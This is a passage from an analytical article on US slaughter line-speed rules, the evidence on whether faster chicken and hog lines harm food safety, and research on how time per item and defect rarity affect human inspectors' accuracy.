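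The same rule changed the traditional staffing table. The eCFR now lists the table's numbers as the "maximum number of inspectors by station", so FSIS can assign fewer. At 1,106 hogs an hour, assigning two head inspectors instead of three would cut each inspector's time per head from 9.8 seconds to 6.5.

### When only an inspector can slow the line

Chicken plants would still have a limit of 175 birds a minute under the 2026 poultry proposal, while NSIS hog plants would have no numerical limit. The Meat Institute answers for the industry in *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry* that inspectors can slow or stop the line in any plant. They can, but a cap limits speed without anyone having to use that power. A plant must ask for permission to exceed a cap. Without a cap, it can speed up until the inspector in charge decides that it has gone too far, orders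 it to slow down and documents the reason.

The grounds for slowing the line are also narrower than they first appear. The 2019 clause covered cases where inspectors could not examine each carcass "within the time available" because of how the plant presented it or the health of the herd. The proposed clause keeps those two causes but drops the words about time. If healthy, cleanly dressed hogs arrive at 1,600 an hour, each of three inspectors has 2.25 seconds per carcass. Neither cause applies, so the speed alone is not clearly a reason to intervene. Elsewhere in the proposal, FSIS writes that it may slow the line whenever it cannot inspect each carcass effectively, and an inspector in charge could rely on that broader statement.

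The other ground is a loss of process control. *USDA proposes to increase line speeds for young chicken, turkey, and swine*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that officials could act on this ground even when carcass inspection was still working. The Safe Food Coalition calls the standard "vague and ill-defined". FSIS defines process control as a food safety system "performing as intended to consistently control hazards", which gives an inspector no figure to cite in a dispute with a plant manager, unlike the running total in the older chicken system.

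An inspector may also not notice that the line is too fast, because missing many defects can feel the same as inspecting healthy hogs. A company would have the same problem if it let its software produce documents without limit until a reviewer objected. FSIS reports that it revoked no waivers during the trials, but its account of them doesn't include how often inspectors slowed a line.

FSIS expects physical limits to restrain line speeds. Hogs are large, and most carcasses must cool before further processing, so a plant can't kill more than its coolers will hold. But a plant that builds a bigger cooler can run its line faster, and its inspectors will have less time for each hog.

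## Whether food safety got worse at faster plants

Most of the evidence comes from chicken plants, and much of it tests the pilot's whole method, which changed several things besides line speed. The largest study is FSIS's *Evaluation of HACCP Inspection Models Project (HIMP)* (2011), which the agency finished five months before it proposed NPIS. It compared the 20 chicken plants in the pilot with 64 traditional plants of similar size, speed and region, mainly using inspection records from 2006 to 2010. The pilot plants were still somewhat faster, averaging 131 birds a minute compared with 115 at the traditional plants.

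### FSIS's 2011 evaluation

The table gives the two main results. The *Salmonella* columns show the share of tested carcasses that were positive. For faeces, FSIS divided the number of violations that offline inspectors recorded by the number of checks they made.

| Year | *Salmonella*, pilot plants | *Salmonella*, comparison plants | Faecal violations per 100 checks, pilot plants | Faecal violations per 100 checks, comparison plants |
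|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 9.0% | 10.8% | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| 2007 | 5.8% | 8.5% | 0.59 | 1.21 |
| 2008 | 4.2% | 7.3% | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| 2009 | 4.9% | 4.3% | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| 2010 | 4.7% | 4.0% | 0.73 | 1.49 |

The pilot plants had significantly less *Salmonella* in the first three years. In 2009 and 2010 they had slightly more, though the difference was small enough to be chance. FSIS says the pilot plants' rates averaged about 80 percent of the others', which is right for the five years together but doesn't show that the advantage had disappeared by the end. The agency later attributed the change to a campaign it began in 2006, which pushed the plants with the most *Salmonella* to improve.

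In 2010, offline inspectors made an average of 14,136 checks at each pilot plant and 8,724 at each comparison plant. For the type of check that mostly looks for faeces, the averages were 10,296 and 3,028.

Multiplying the checks by the violation rates gives about 77 faecal violations a year at a pilot plant and 49 at a comparison plant. The pilot plants therefore had more violations in total but fewer per check. This helps explain a dispute in the comments on the 2014 rule, summarised in the Federal Register. A consumer group had counted 93 and 173 faecal violations at two pilot plants, against 19 and 23 at two traditional ones, while FSIS said the pilot plants were cleaner. FSIS is right that the rate is the fairer measure, because inspectors who look more often will find more. But the result is less firm than it looks in the table, because FSIS found no statistically significant difference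 between the two groups when it ran a regression on the number of faecal violations and adjusted for the number of checks.

FSIS also tested whether line speed itself affected faecal violations or *Salmonella* and found no effect on either. The *Salmonella* test used only the ten pilot plants that FSIS had sampled in 2010, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The fastest of them averaged 162 birds a minute, well below 175.

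The best evidence for pre-sorting concerns septicaemia and toxaemia. Offline inspectors at the pilot plants found these conditions in about eight birds per million after sorting. Inspectors at the comparison plants, who saw unsorted birds, found these conditions in about 1,100 per million in 2010. If diseased birds arrived equally often at both kinds of plant, the pilot's sorters removed more than 99 percent of the diseased birds. FSIS reports only a 14-fold difference because its comparison used a pilot rate ten times too high.

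The 99 percent may still overstate how well the sorters did, because offline inspectors checked the birds after the plant had removed the organs and could not see a swollen liver or spleen. Discard counts don't confirm the figure either. Sorters at the pilot plants recorded discarding 0.23 percent of all birds in 2010, while inspectors at the comparison plants condemned 0.30 percent. FSIS says the sorters' count is incomplete because they only had to report the birds they discarded at the sorting station.

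### What the online inspectors caught

The evaluation also contains the closest thing to a measurement of the online inspectors' performance. In two years they looked at 2.97 billion birds at the pilot plants and stopped 26,815 for visible faeces, or nine per million. Offline inspectors, who sampled birds just before the online inspectors saw them, found faeces on 2,994 out of 3.82 million, or 783 per million. At that rate, about 2.3 million contaminated birds would have reached the online inspectors. Consumer groups concluded that the online inspectors had missed 88 of every 89 contaminated birds.

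FSIS rejected the comparison. Offline inspectors took their regular samples at random, but they took extra ones when someone had already noticed too many defects, which raised their rate. FSIS had not recorded how many of the 2,994 finds came from the extra samples, so it said nobody could compare the two rates.

The objection is sound, but the online inspectors' sensitivity would still be low unless the bias was very large. FSIS calculated the figure of 3.82 million birds from the regular samples alone, at 80 birds per line per shift. Suppose that nine-tenths of the 2,994 finds came from the extra samples. The regular samples would then have included about 78 birds with faeces per million, and the online inspectors' nine per million would mean a sensitivity of about 12 percent. For their sensitivity to reach 50 percent, only about 69 of the finds could have come from regular samples.

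This doesn't show that line speed was to blame. An offline inspector takes the bird off the line and may examine it inside and out for up to a minute, while an online inspector sees only the outside. *Setting the Record Straight on the Obama Administration's Privatized Poultry Inspection System* (2014), by the consumer group Food & Water Watch, reports that most of the faecal violations in the pilot records the group obtained involved the inside of the body cavity. A slower line would not have helped an online inspector see those.

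FSIS drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It treated the 26,815 birds as evidence that online inspectors "can inspect sufficiently to detect adulterated carcasses", and decided that a second inspector on each line was unnecessary. The count proves that inspectors caught some contaminated birds, but they could have caught that many while missing 99 percent of the contaminated birds on the line.

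### The auditors' objections

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the pilot twice. GAO's *Food Safety* (2001) examined early data from 11 chicken plants, each compared with its own record under traditional inspection. The pilot had no control group. Many plants had added antimicrobial rinses after it began, so a fall in bacteria could have come from the rinses rather than the new inspection system. The plants had also volunteered, and FSIS did not require them to train their sorters. USDA answered that its other studies used similar designs and that such an experiment was hard to run without volunteers.

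A contractor and FSIS's own inspectors had both measured defects at these plants, with different results. The contractor found that none of the 11 plants met all seven of the pilot's standards. Most failed the faeces standard, although they had also failed it under traditional inspection. The inspectors found that seven out of ten plants met six of the seven standards.

That discrepancy weakens one of the headline claims of the 2011 evaluation, that faecal contamination at the pilot plants was 19 times below the standard. FSIS had derived the standard, 1.5 percent of birds, from the contractor's measurements under traditional inspection, then compared it with what its own inspectors found at the pilot plants a decade later. The change of examiner may explain some of the 19-fold gap. The standard was also lenient, since FSIS had set it at a level that three-quarters of the original plants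 already met.

GAO also surveyed people who worked in the pilot, and 71 percent of 210 inspectors and veterinarians thought product safety was as good as or better than under the traditional system. These are opinions, but they come from people who saw both systems, and the inspectors' union was fighting the pilot in court.

Figures conflict on whether *Salmonella* rates fell after plants joined the pilot. In early results from seven plants, FSIS found 5.5 percent of samples positive under the pilot, compared with 6.1 percent before it. A consumer group later calculated from FSIS data for 1998 to 2007 that 14 of the 20 pilot plants had done better under traditional inspection. FSIS replied by comparing the pilot plants with other plants between 2006 and 2010, which doesn't settle whether the pilot plants got worse after joining.

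After the first GAO report, FSIS hired a team of poultry and statistics experts to review the pilot. The team had some reservations but judged the design valid, calling the methods "perhaps the best available options". Alfred Almanza, then head of FSIS, later described the team as independent. The National Alliance for Food Safety, a university-linked body, chose the members, but FSIS paid for the review and supplied the documents. The review dates from 2002, so it doesn't cover how FSIS analysed the later data.

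By 2011 FSIS had added a comparison group. GAO's *Food Safety* (2013) found that this had not solved the problem, because the *Salmonella* samples came from a general testing programme that visited different plants each year. FSIS officials could not say how many plants were in each year's figures, and the number of samples fell by more than half between 2006 and 2010. The agency had more than ten years of data on visible defects but used only two periods of about two years each. The rest was on paper forms in the plants, which FSIS considered too much work to compile.

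GAO also objected that FSIS had applied the chicken results to turkeys without evaluating the five turkey plants in the pilot. The two species had different defect standards, and inspectors tested for *Salmonella* by rinsing a whole chicken but only swabbing parts of a turkey. GAO concluded that FSIS could not generalize from 20 volunteer chicken plants to the country's 239 chicken and 96 turkey plants.

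FSIS defended its sample by saying that the volunteer plants varied in location, ownership and equipment much as the industry did, and that it had sampled *Salmonella* in the same way at both groups of plants. Almanza wrote in *Full Disclosure*, a public reply, that a system like the pilot would prevent at least 5,000 illnesses a year and that GAO had not considered public health. The 2014 rule took its expected health benefit from a statistical model in which plants with more unscheduled offline checks had fewer *Salmonella*-positive samples. The predicted benefit therefore comes from work done away from the line and does not depend on what the online inspector catches.

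GAO later closed its recommendations as implemented. FSIS had disclosed the limits of its cost data, and GAO noted that the agency had dropped the increase in line speed from the final rule. The 2026 proposal would restore that increase.

### The 64 and 87 percent "error rates"

The most quoted figures against the pilot come from Food & Water Watch. In 2011 the group requested inspection records from 11 chicken and three turkey plants. In January 2012 FSIS sent more than 5,000 pages of handwritten tally sheets covering the first shift from January to August 2011, and the group added them up by hand. ISHN's *Food safety group* (2015), a report in a workplace safety magazine, gives the average "error rate" of company sorters for one category of defect as 64 percent at the chicken plants and 87 percent at the turkey plants.

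The category covers dressing defects such as feathers, oil glands and bits of windpipe left on the bird. These affect quality, and FSIS does not count them as food safety defects. More seriously, 208 of the 229 violation records from March to August 2011 were for visible faeces.

The 64 percent appears to be a share of the birds that offline inspectors sampled after sorting, 20 to 80 per line per shift. FSIS's figures for the same category support this reading. The 2011 evaluation found these defects on 66.4 percent of sampled birds at the pilot's chicken plants, and an earlier table, FSIS's *HIMP Redesign Achievement of Performance Standards Young Chicken Plants*, gives 60.8 percent in a column labeled "% of carcasses".

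On that reading, 64 percent is the share of birds that still had a defect after sorting. A miss rate would instead be a share of the birds that had the defect when they reached the sorters, a number nobody recorded. If 80 of 100 birds arrived with stray feathers and 64 still had them after sorting, the sorters missed 80 percent, compared with 64 percent if all 100 had arrived that way. Unless the plant added defects after sorting, the true miss rate for this category was at least as high as the figure Food & Water Watch published.

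But this doesn't show that company sorters did worse than federal inspectors. Under traditional inspection, a quarter of the original chicken plants left such defects on at least 80 percent of birds, and a quarter of the turkey plants left them on at least 95.9 percent. With so many birds affected under both systems, plants weren't really trying to remove every feather under either one, and they can take off many of these defects later when they cut up the bird.

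FSIS's own data for the pilot plants provide better evidence of decline. The share of sampled chickens with these dressing defects rose from 54.4 percent in 2000–2001 to 66.4 percent in 2009–2010, and the share with bruises and other processing defects rose from 26.3 to 34.1 percent. Over the same period, disease-related quality defects and spilled digestive contents became rarer. All of these stayed below the pilot's standards.

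After most of the country's large plants had become eligible for NPIS, Food & Water Watch's *Privatized Inspection System Produces More Contaminated Chicken* (2018) reported that 30 percent of NPIS plants failed the federal *Salmonella* standard and that they were more likely to fail than other plants. Showing that NPIS caused the difference would require the same plants' results from before they switched. The finding is also weak evidence about the effect of line speed, because in January 2018 only the former pilot plants could run NPIS lines above 140 birds a minute.

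### Cox's study of 97 plants

The most direct test of line speed is *Higher line speed in young chicken slaughter establishments* (Cox, 2020). Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, used FSIS data from 97 chicken plants between July 2018 and July 2019. A veterinarian at each plant reported its line speeds in a weekly questionnaire, and Cox matched the speeds with the *Salmonella* samples that FSIS inspectors took and the violations they recorded.

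The plants' average line speed had almost no correlation with their average *Salmonella* rate (a coefficient of 0.0047, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Straight and curved regression lines were also consistent with the same *Salmonella* rate at all speeds. A machine-learning method that held other variables constant indicated slightly less *Salmonella* and fewer violations at the fastest plants. Cox suggests that some unidentified variable was responsible for the difference, and doesn't claim that speed made the chicken cleaner.

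One strength of the study is that it used the government's own *Salmonella* samples, since plants do not always follow their testing agreements. The USDA Office of Inspector General found that three turkey plants in the programme that grants such waivers had either not taken extra samples after too many positives or not applied their controls at the agreed limits.

The study's main weakness is selection bias. FSIS gave waivers only to plants that met the *Salmonella* standard, so it had used the study's main outcome to decide which plants could run fast. The plants then chose their own speeds, partly according to how well they could control their process.

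This could hide an effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that the plants that won waivers had 3 percent positive samples at 140 birds a minute, while the rest had 4 percent. If a higher speed then raised the waiver plants' rate to 4 percent, the two groups would look identical, even though contamination at the faster plants had risen by a third. Comparing each plant before and after its waiver would reveal such a rise, but Cox had too little data to do this in detail. The study also had no information on flock health or inspection practices, and too few *Campylobacter* results to be useful.

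USDA had an interest in the answer, because FSIS supplied the data and was collecting it to decide whether to allow higher speeds more widely. A USDA research contract also helped pay for developing the modelling approach. Cox declares no conflict of interest. The funding is no reason to dismiss a result that shows so little difference with line speed, but outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis, because only FSIS staff and authorised industry users can access the database.

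The violation records are fair evidence of how well the sorters work, since an offline inspector can examine ten birds as carefully at 175 a minute as at 140. But a contaminated bird that the online inspector misses produces no record. In the pilot, even a bird that the inspector caught produced no record. All 20 chicken plants had placed their official control point for faeces after the inspector's station, so the inspector stopped the line without writing up a violation. If this practice continued under NPIS, the share of contaminated birds that an online inspector catches could fall from 50 percent to 10 percent with hardly any change in the violation counts.

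### Why *Salmonella* can't grade an inspector

By then, European scientists had questioned whether looking at carcasses protects people from the main bacteria at all. Bøtner, Broom and colleagues (2012) ranked the biological hazards in poultry for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in *Scientific Opinion on the public health hazards to be covered by inspection*. *Salmonella*, *Campylobacter* and bacteria carrying certain antibiotic-resistance genes ranked highest, and traditional visual inspection detects none of them. The scientists proposed replacing visual inspection after slaughter with targets for bacteria on the carcass and checks on each plant's hygiene.

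EFSA's statement on the opinion, *Poultry meat inspection*, calls visual inspection valuable for monitoring animal disease and welfare, and warns that information from farms could replace only part of what inspectors learn. But for the bacteria that cause most illness in people, the opinion supports FSIS's case for moving effort from the line to sampling and hygiene.

It also means that a low *Salmonella* rate doesn't prove that inspection was good. Faeces carry the bacteria onto the meat, so an inspector who stops dirty birds may keep some *Salmonella* out of the chiller. But in Cox's data, none of the other variables, including violations for visible faeces and the number of condemned birds, significantly predicted a plant's *Salmonella* rate.

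Even for visible disease, the condition of the product can say little about the reviewer. Let *d* be the share of birds that are diseased before sorting, *r* the share of those that the sorters remove, and *s* the online inspector's sensitivity. Then

share of birds that pass with disease = *d* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *s*).

If sorters remove 99 percent of the 1,100 diseased birds per million from the comparison plants, 11 per million reach the inspector. An inspector who catches half lets 5.5 through, and one who catches none lets all 11 through. Routine checks of 80 birds per line per shift would take years to reveal the difference at a single plant. Both rates are also far below the 110 per million that would pass if one in ten of the original 1,100 were missed, so consumers might lose little if the online inspector stopped noticing disease altogether.

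An unchanged *Salmonella* rate is therefore evidence that plants kept their process under control at higher speeds. It is weak evidence about whether the inspectors on those lines still catch the problems they are there to find, so the safety record does little to test the fourth premise, that reviewers miss more when they have too little time.

### A study that would measure it

A second inspector could re-examine birds that the online inspector has passed, but this would be slow. At the evaluation's rate of about eight birds with visible faeces per 10,000, a study would have to examine half a million birds to find 400. At up to a minute each, that could take more than 8,000 hours.

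Putting known defects on the line would be much quicker. Offline inspectors already find contaminated birds in their samples. They could hang some of these back on the line, note their positions without telling the online inspector which they were, and take any that the inspector missed off the line before the chiller. The inspector's sensitivity would be the share of these birds stopped. If it fell from 50 percent at 140 birds a minute to 40 percent at 175, a trial with 400 such birds at each speed would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop.

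The researchers would need to vary the speed at random between shifts in the same plant, so that differences in flocks and equipment did not distort the result. They would also need to add the defective birds sparingly, because inspectors might look harder if they saw one every few minutes. They would need to record dirt inside the cavity separately, since an inspector who can see only the outside will miss it at any speed. The trial should also include 35 birds a minute, the old maximum for each inspector, to test the effect of the 2014 staffing cut.

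## How time per item affects what human inspectors find

Without such a trial, evidence on whether hurried reviewers miss more has to come from other research. Engineers have timed poultry inspectors, and psychologists have counted what people miss when they search microchips, X-rays and computer screens.

### Timing inspectors on the line

USDA's *Efficiency in Poultry Evisceration and Inspection Operations* (1968) reports a study the department commissioned to find how long its poultry inspectors needed for each bird. Researchers filmed inspectors on eight lines in seven plants around the Delmarva Peninsula, choosing those who had good hand technique and seemed unlikely to mind the camera. They timed each inspector over at least ten birds in a row. A supervisor re-examined the birds afterwards, and the researchers discarded the film of any inspection that was inadequate.

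An acceptable inspection took about three seconds. On the common layout with four inspectors, an inspector spent 2.3 seconds examining the bird, half a second reaching for the next one, and an average of 0.2 seconds condemning birds or signalling to the employee who trimmed them. At that pace each inspector could handle 20 birds a minute, while other layouts allowed between 18.5 and 22.7. On a line with a single inspector, hanging the birds 12 inches apart instead of six added more than one bird a minute.

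An inspector on a line running at 175 birds a minute has about a ninth of that time. But the jobs differ, because the inspectors in the 1968 study performed the full two-handed routine on unsorted birds. The researchers kept only the film of acceptable inspections, so their data don't show how many defects inspectors miss when they have less than three seconds. USDA reported, from experience rather than measurement, that inspectors worked best at a pace between "too slow" and "too fast", and that those with too much time got bored.

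For *Prerequisites of inspection conditions for uniform post-mortem inspection in broiler chicken slaughterhouses* (2021), Törmä, Lundén and colleagues visited four Finnish plants that together slaughter more than 99 percent of the country's broilers, the chickens raised for meat. Each inspector had 0.28 to 0.90 seconds per bird. A pace of 0.28 seconds per bird is about 214 birds a minute, faster than any US waiver allows. But every bird passed several inspectors, some after plucking and others after gutting. The two faster plants had six inspectors on average, twice as many as the slower two. A plant's inspectors had a combined 1.7 to 2.7 seconds for each bird.

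The inspectors could not spend all of that time inspecting, because at three of the plants they also did jobs such as rehanging fallen carcasses, pulling out organs that the machines had left behind and removing stray feathers. Törmä and colleagues calculated that these jobs left 1.4 to 1.7 seconds per bird for inspection. Line speed differed about threefold between the slowest plant and the fastest, but inspection time differed by only about a fifth, because the faster plants used more inspectors. Even so, inspectors at one plant could not properly examine body cavities at all, and at the other three they could tilt only a few suspicious birds to look inside. The researchers did not count missed defects.

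Inspectors also disagree for reasons unrelated to time. Between 1985 and 1989, researchers re-examined about 26,800 broiler carcasses that inspectors had approved or condemned. Their decisions matched the inspectors' for 83 to 86 percent of the birds, and more often for approved birds than for condemned ones. These figures don't measure the inspectors' sensitivity, because the researchers and inspectors used somewhat different criteria and a mismatch didn't always mean that the inspector had overlooked something.

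Inspectors' criteria for recording lesions can differ widely. *Development and test of a visual-only meat inspection system for heavy pigs* (Ghidini, Zanardi and colleagues, 2018) compared two groups of veterinarians in Italy who recorded lesions on the same 38,929 pigs. The line ran at less than half the US cap of 1,106 an hour. The visual group only looked at the carcasses, while the other group also cut and felt them. The visual group recorded 52 lesions per 100 pigs and the other group 42. The visual group recorded 674 injuries and the other group 103. Before the comparison, the visual inspectors received written definitions and further training, and the variation in their total lesion counts fell from 40 percent of the average to 11 percent.

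### What happens when inspectors speed up

In the most detailed speed experiment, Schoonard, Gould and Miller (1973), in *Studies of Visual Inspection*, asked nine experienced inspectors to look for flaws in microchips through a microscope. Of the 990 chips, 18 percent had flaws. Each inspector worked at her normal speed of a few seconds per chip, at twice that speed and at three slower speeds, and judged 792 chips at each speed. The hardest flaws in the table are places where parts of the circuit touch when they shouldn't or become too narrow.

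| Time per chip | Flawed chips missed | Hardest flaws missed | Sound chips rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the normal time | 29.6% | 86.4% | 1.8% |
| Normal | 23.2% | 56.0% | 2.2% |
| 1.5 times normal | 16.5% | 46.0% | 2.1% |
| 2 times normal | 18.0% | 46.5% | 3.1% |
| 3 times normal | 16.4% | 42.6% | 2.6% |

The time per chip varied sixfold, but the miss rate for flawed chips less than doubled. Giving inspectors more than 1.5 times the normal time made no clear difference. With half the normal time, they still missed about 24 percent of faulty or misplaced solder drops, but they missed 86 percent of the hardest flaws, up from 56 percent. The average miss rate can therefore look tolerable even when inspectors miss most defects of one kind.

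More time would not have corrected every mistake. In a side test, nine people searched photographs for solder drops that had lost too much of their volume, and they accepted 86 percent of the faulty chips. They were judging the drops by diameter, and a small loss of diameter means a larger loss of volume.

The experiment probably didn't come close to the speed of a chicken line. Schoonard and colleagues also recorded inspectors' gaze, which typically rested on one spot for about 0.2 seconds. At that rate, an inspector can look at about eight spots in 1.71 seconds, but only one or two in 0.34 seconds. Skilled inspectors may need to look at fewer spots, since the two most accurate of the five whose eye movements the researchers analysed were also the fastest.

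The pattern is similar in other industries. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973) describes seven studies in which speed and accuracy traded off in much the same way, whatever the product. It also gives a method for finding the most economical speed and, from that, the number of inspectors to employ. The method makes sense for a factory that pays for its own missed defects, but a slaughterhouse gains from a faster line while its customers may bear part of the cost of a missed defect.

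Dividing up the work may help. In *A Study of Self-Paced and Machine-Paced Inspection*, Schlegel and Beneke found that people did better when they searched for one type of flaw than for three. Hog inspectors already split the job by body part, but an NPIS inspector has to look for everything at once.

In a 2015 pilot study, five radiologists read abdominal and pelvic CT scans at their normal pace and at about twice that pace. They had major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at the faster speed, and four of the five did worse when hurried. Lead author Evgeniya Sokolovskaya said in an interview, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), that a larger study at several hospitals would help confirm the result.

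Records from ordinary hospital work are less clear. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) covers a two-year study at a London teaching hospital, where speed seemed to matter less than other human and technical factors. Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* covers a study that linked errors in reading brain and spine scans to busier shifts, but also to longer reading times. Difficult scans take longer to read and are easier to get wrong, so slow readings can contain more errors even if hurrying causes mistakes. Cox's study of chicken plants has a related problem with selection bias.

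The pilot avoids that problem by setting the pace, but it had only five readers. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* quotes Muroff and Berlin warning against generalising from studies with so few radiologists and scans.

### Rare defects and wandering attention

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers search for targets that were present in half of the trials or in 1 percent of them. The share they missed rose from 7 percent with common targets to 30 percent with rare ones. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, researchers have since found the same effect in searches of baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and road scenes.

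Rarity can also affect experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, so that only about 1 percent of scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent. The setting had changed as well as the frequency, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

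*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a recent review of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, supports the general finding. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to say that no target was there, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Time limits made no detectable difference to the effect. It was larger in experiments where people learned after every search whether they had been right. Few inspectors get such feedback, so laboratory experiments may overstate the problem at work. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may mean researchers were more likely to publish striking results.

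*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. The researchers repeated their own earlier experiment on a larger scale, with 60 people looking for a letter T among Ls. After one in four searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People's minds generally wandered more when the T was rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering was the main reason for the extra misses. The researchers still think rarity has some direct effect, partly because statistical models without a direct effect were often only slightly better than models with one.

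Pre-sorting removes defective birds, but it also makes the remaining ones rarer, so the inspector may become less likely to notice them. This complicates FSIS's case for a shorter look. At the pilot plants' rate of about eight birds per million after sorting, an online inspector at 175 birds a minute would encounter a case of septicaemia or toxaemia about once every 12 hours. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game in which players spotted 92 percent of prohibited items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Septicaemia and toxaemia were rarer than 0.15 percent even before sorting, so traditional inspectors faced the same difficulty. The game's results can't be used to predict how many diseased birds a trained inspector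 would miss.

Slowing the line may not solve this problem. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was adding short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had some success planting known targets among the ordinary searches, again with feedback, but people mainly got better at finding the kinds of target that were planted. If the same holds on a slaughter line, planting birds with visible faeces would do little to help an inspector notice septicaemia.

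Some misses may be hasty responses. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer. A poultry inspector who has second thoughts can stop the line, but at 175 birds a minute, almost three more birds pass with each second of hesitation.

Attention can also fade over a long shift. *Increased error rates in preliminary reports issued by radiology residents* links errors by trainee radiologists to working more than ten hours without a break. But the chip inspectors showed no decline during half-day sessions.

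Much of the older research on fading attention used signals that appeared briefly and then vanished. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Birds on a slaughter line pass quickly, like the signals in the older experiments, so an inspector whose mind wanders for one second can miss three of them. Someone reviewing a document can reread it if there is time.

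### A formula for search time

Search theory, the mathematics of looking for things, offers a simple way to estimate what an inspector loses with less time. Suppose a bird has one visible defect and the inspector's gaze moves over it at random. If the defect is equally likely to catch the inspector's eye at every moment, the chance of finding it is

P = 1 − exp(−t/T).

Here *t* is the time per item and *T* is the typical search time, the average time the inspector would need to find the defect if the bird stayed in view. In each short interval, the inspector finds the same fraction of the remaining defects, so the number left shrinks exponentially. When *t* equals *T*, the inspector has found 63 percent of the defects. With more time, the inspector finds more, but at a decreasing rate.

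The table applies the formula to three illustrative values of *T*, which were not measured in poultry inspection. It uses the times per bird for SIS at full speed, NPIS at 140 birds a minute and NPIS at 175. The last column gives the share of defects that sorters must remove for NPIS at 175 birds a minute to let through no more defects than SIS.

| Typical search time | Caught in 1.71 seconds | Caught in 0.43 seconds | Caught in 0.34 seconds | Pre-sorting needed at 0.34 seconds |
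|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 97% | 58% | 50% | 94% |
| 1 second | 82% | 35% | 29% | 75% |
| 3 seconds | 43% | 13% | 11% | 37% |

To see where the 75 percent comes from, suppose that 200 birds in 10,000 have a defect and *T* is one second. SIS inspectors miss 18 percent of them, or 36. The inspector on the fastest line misses 71 percent of the defects that arrive, so no more than 51 can arrive if the number getting through is to stay at 36. The sorters must therefore remove 149 of the 200. In general, the share they need to remove is

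1 − exp(−(*t*₁ − *t*₂)/*T*),

where *t*₁ is the longer time and *t*₂ the shorter one. The number of defects at the start makes no difference. Sorters need to remove a larger share of the easy defects, because a slower inspector would have caught nearly all of those.

The pilot's sorters seem to have removed more than 99 percent of birds with septicaemia or toxaemia, which would be enough for all three rows. Nobody recorded how many birds with visible faeces reached the sorters, so the share they removed is unknown.

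The calculation assumes that the defects left after sorting are no harder to spot than the ones the sorters removed. They probably are harder, since sorters will tend to overlook the same subtle signs that inspectors do. Suppose that 150 of the 200 defects are easy, with a *T* of half a second, and 50 are hard, with a *T* of three seconds. The SIS inspectors would let 33 through in total. If the sorters removed three-quarters of each kind, the fast system would let 30 through. If they instead removed all the easy defects and none of the hard ones, which is also 75 percent of the total, the inspector would let 45 of the 50 hard ones through. To match SIS, the sorters would also have to remove 13 of the hard defects, bringing the total share removed to about 81 percent.

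The chip experiment suggests that the formula often exaggerates the effect of time. Inspectors missed 23 percent of flawed chips at normal speed. The formula predicts that they would miss 48 percent in half the time and only 1 percent in three times as long, but they missed 30 percent and 16 percent. For the hardest flaws, though, they missed 86 percent in half the time, more than the 75 percent the formula predicts.

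One reason for the poor fit is that the formula covers only the search for a mark. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes baggage screening as a visual search followed by a decision. Extra search time does not help an inspector who sees a defect and wrongly decides that it is harmless. The formula also leaves out other tasks, such as telling plant employees what to trim. SIS inspectors spent some of their 1.71 seconds on this, so they had less time to search than the table assumes.

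The formula also implies that several short looks are as good as one long look of the same total time, which is true only if different inspectors miss different things. If so, six Finnish inspectors with 0.28 seconds each would do about as well as one with 1.7 seconds. Two chip inspectors who each missed 23 percent of flaws independently would both miss the same flaw only about 5 percent of the time. Schoonard and colleagues found that their inspectors agreed too often for this to hold, with all nine giving the same verdict on 79 percent of the chips. A second reviewer therefore adds less than this calculation suggests.

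### One bad bird and a bad flock

A hurried inspector may miss most defective birds and still notice that a whole flock is diseased. The inspector in the illustration who has 0.34 seconds per bird has a sensitivity of 29 percent, so a single diseased bird has a 71 percent chance of getting past. If *n* birds have the same disease and the inspector's chances of noticing it in each are independent, the probability of catching at least one is 1 − 0.71ⁿ, which is 82 percent for five birds, 97 percent for ten and 99.9 percent for 20.

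One catch could be an isolated case, so suppose the inspector becomes suspicious after three. If a tenth of the flock is diseased, the third catch comes after about 103 birds on average, or 35 seconds at 175 birds a minute. By then the inspector has missed about seven diseased birds. At the slower system's 82 percent sensitivity, the inspector would have missed less than one on average. In a healthier flock with one diseased bird per 1,000, the hurried inspector would catch only one every 20 minutes. The two flocks look very different to the hurried inspector, who misses 71 percent of the diseased birds in both.

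In practice, inspectors may do better than this with a bad flock. USDA observed in 1968 that once a disease had appeared repeatedly over a short time, inspectors expected it throughout the flock. They could then condemn affected birds without completing the full routine. Research on rare targets also suggests that people miss fewer defects when those defects become common.

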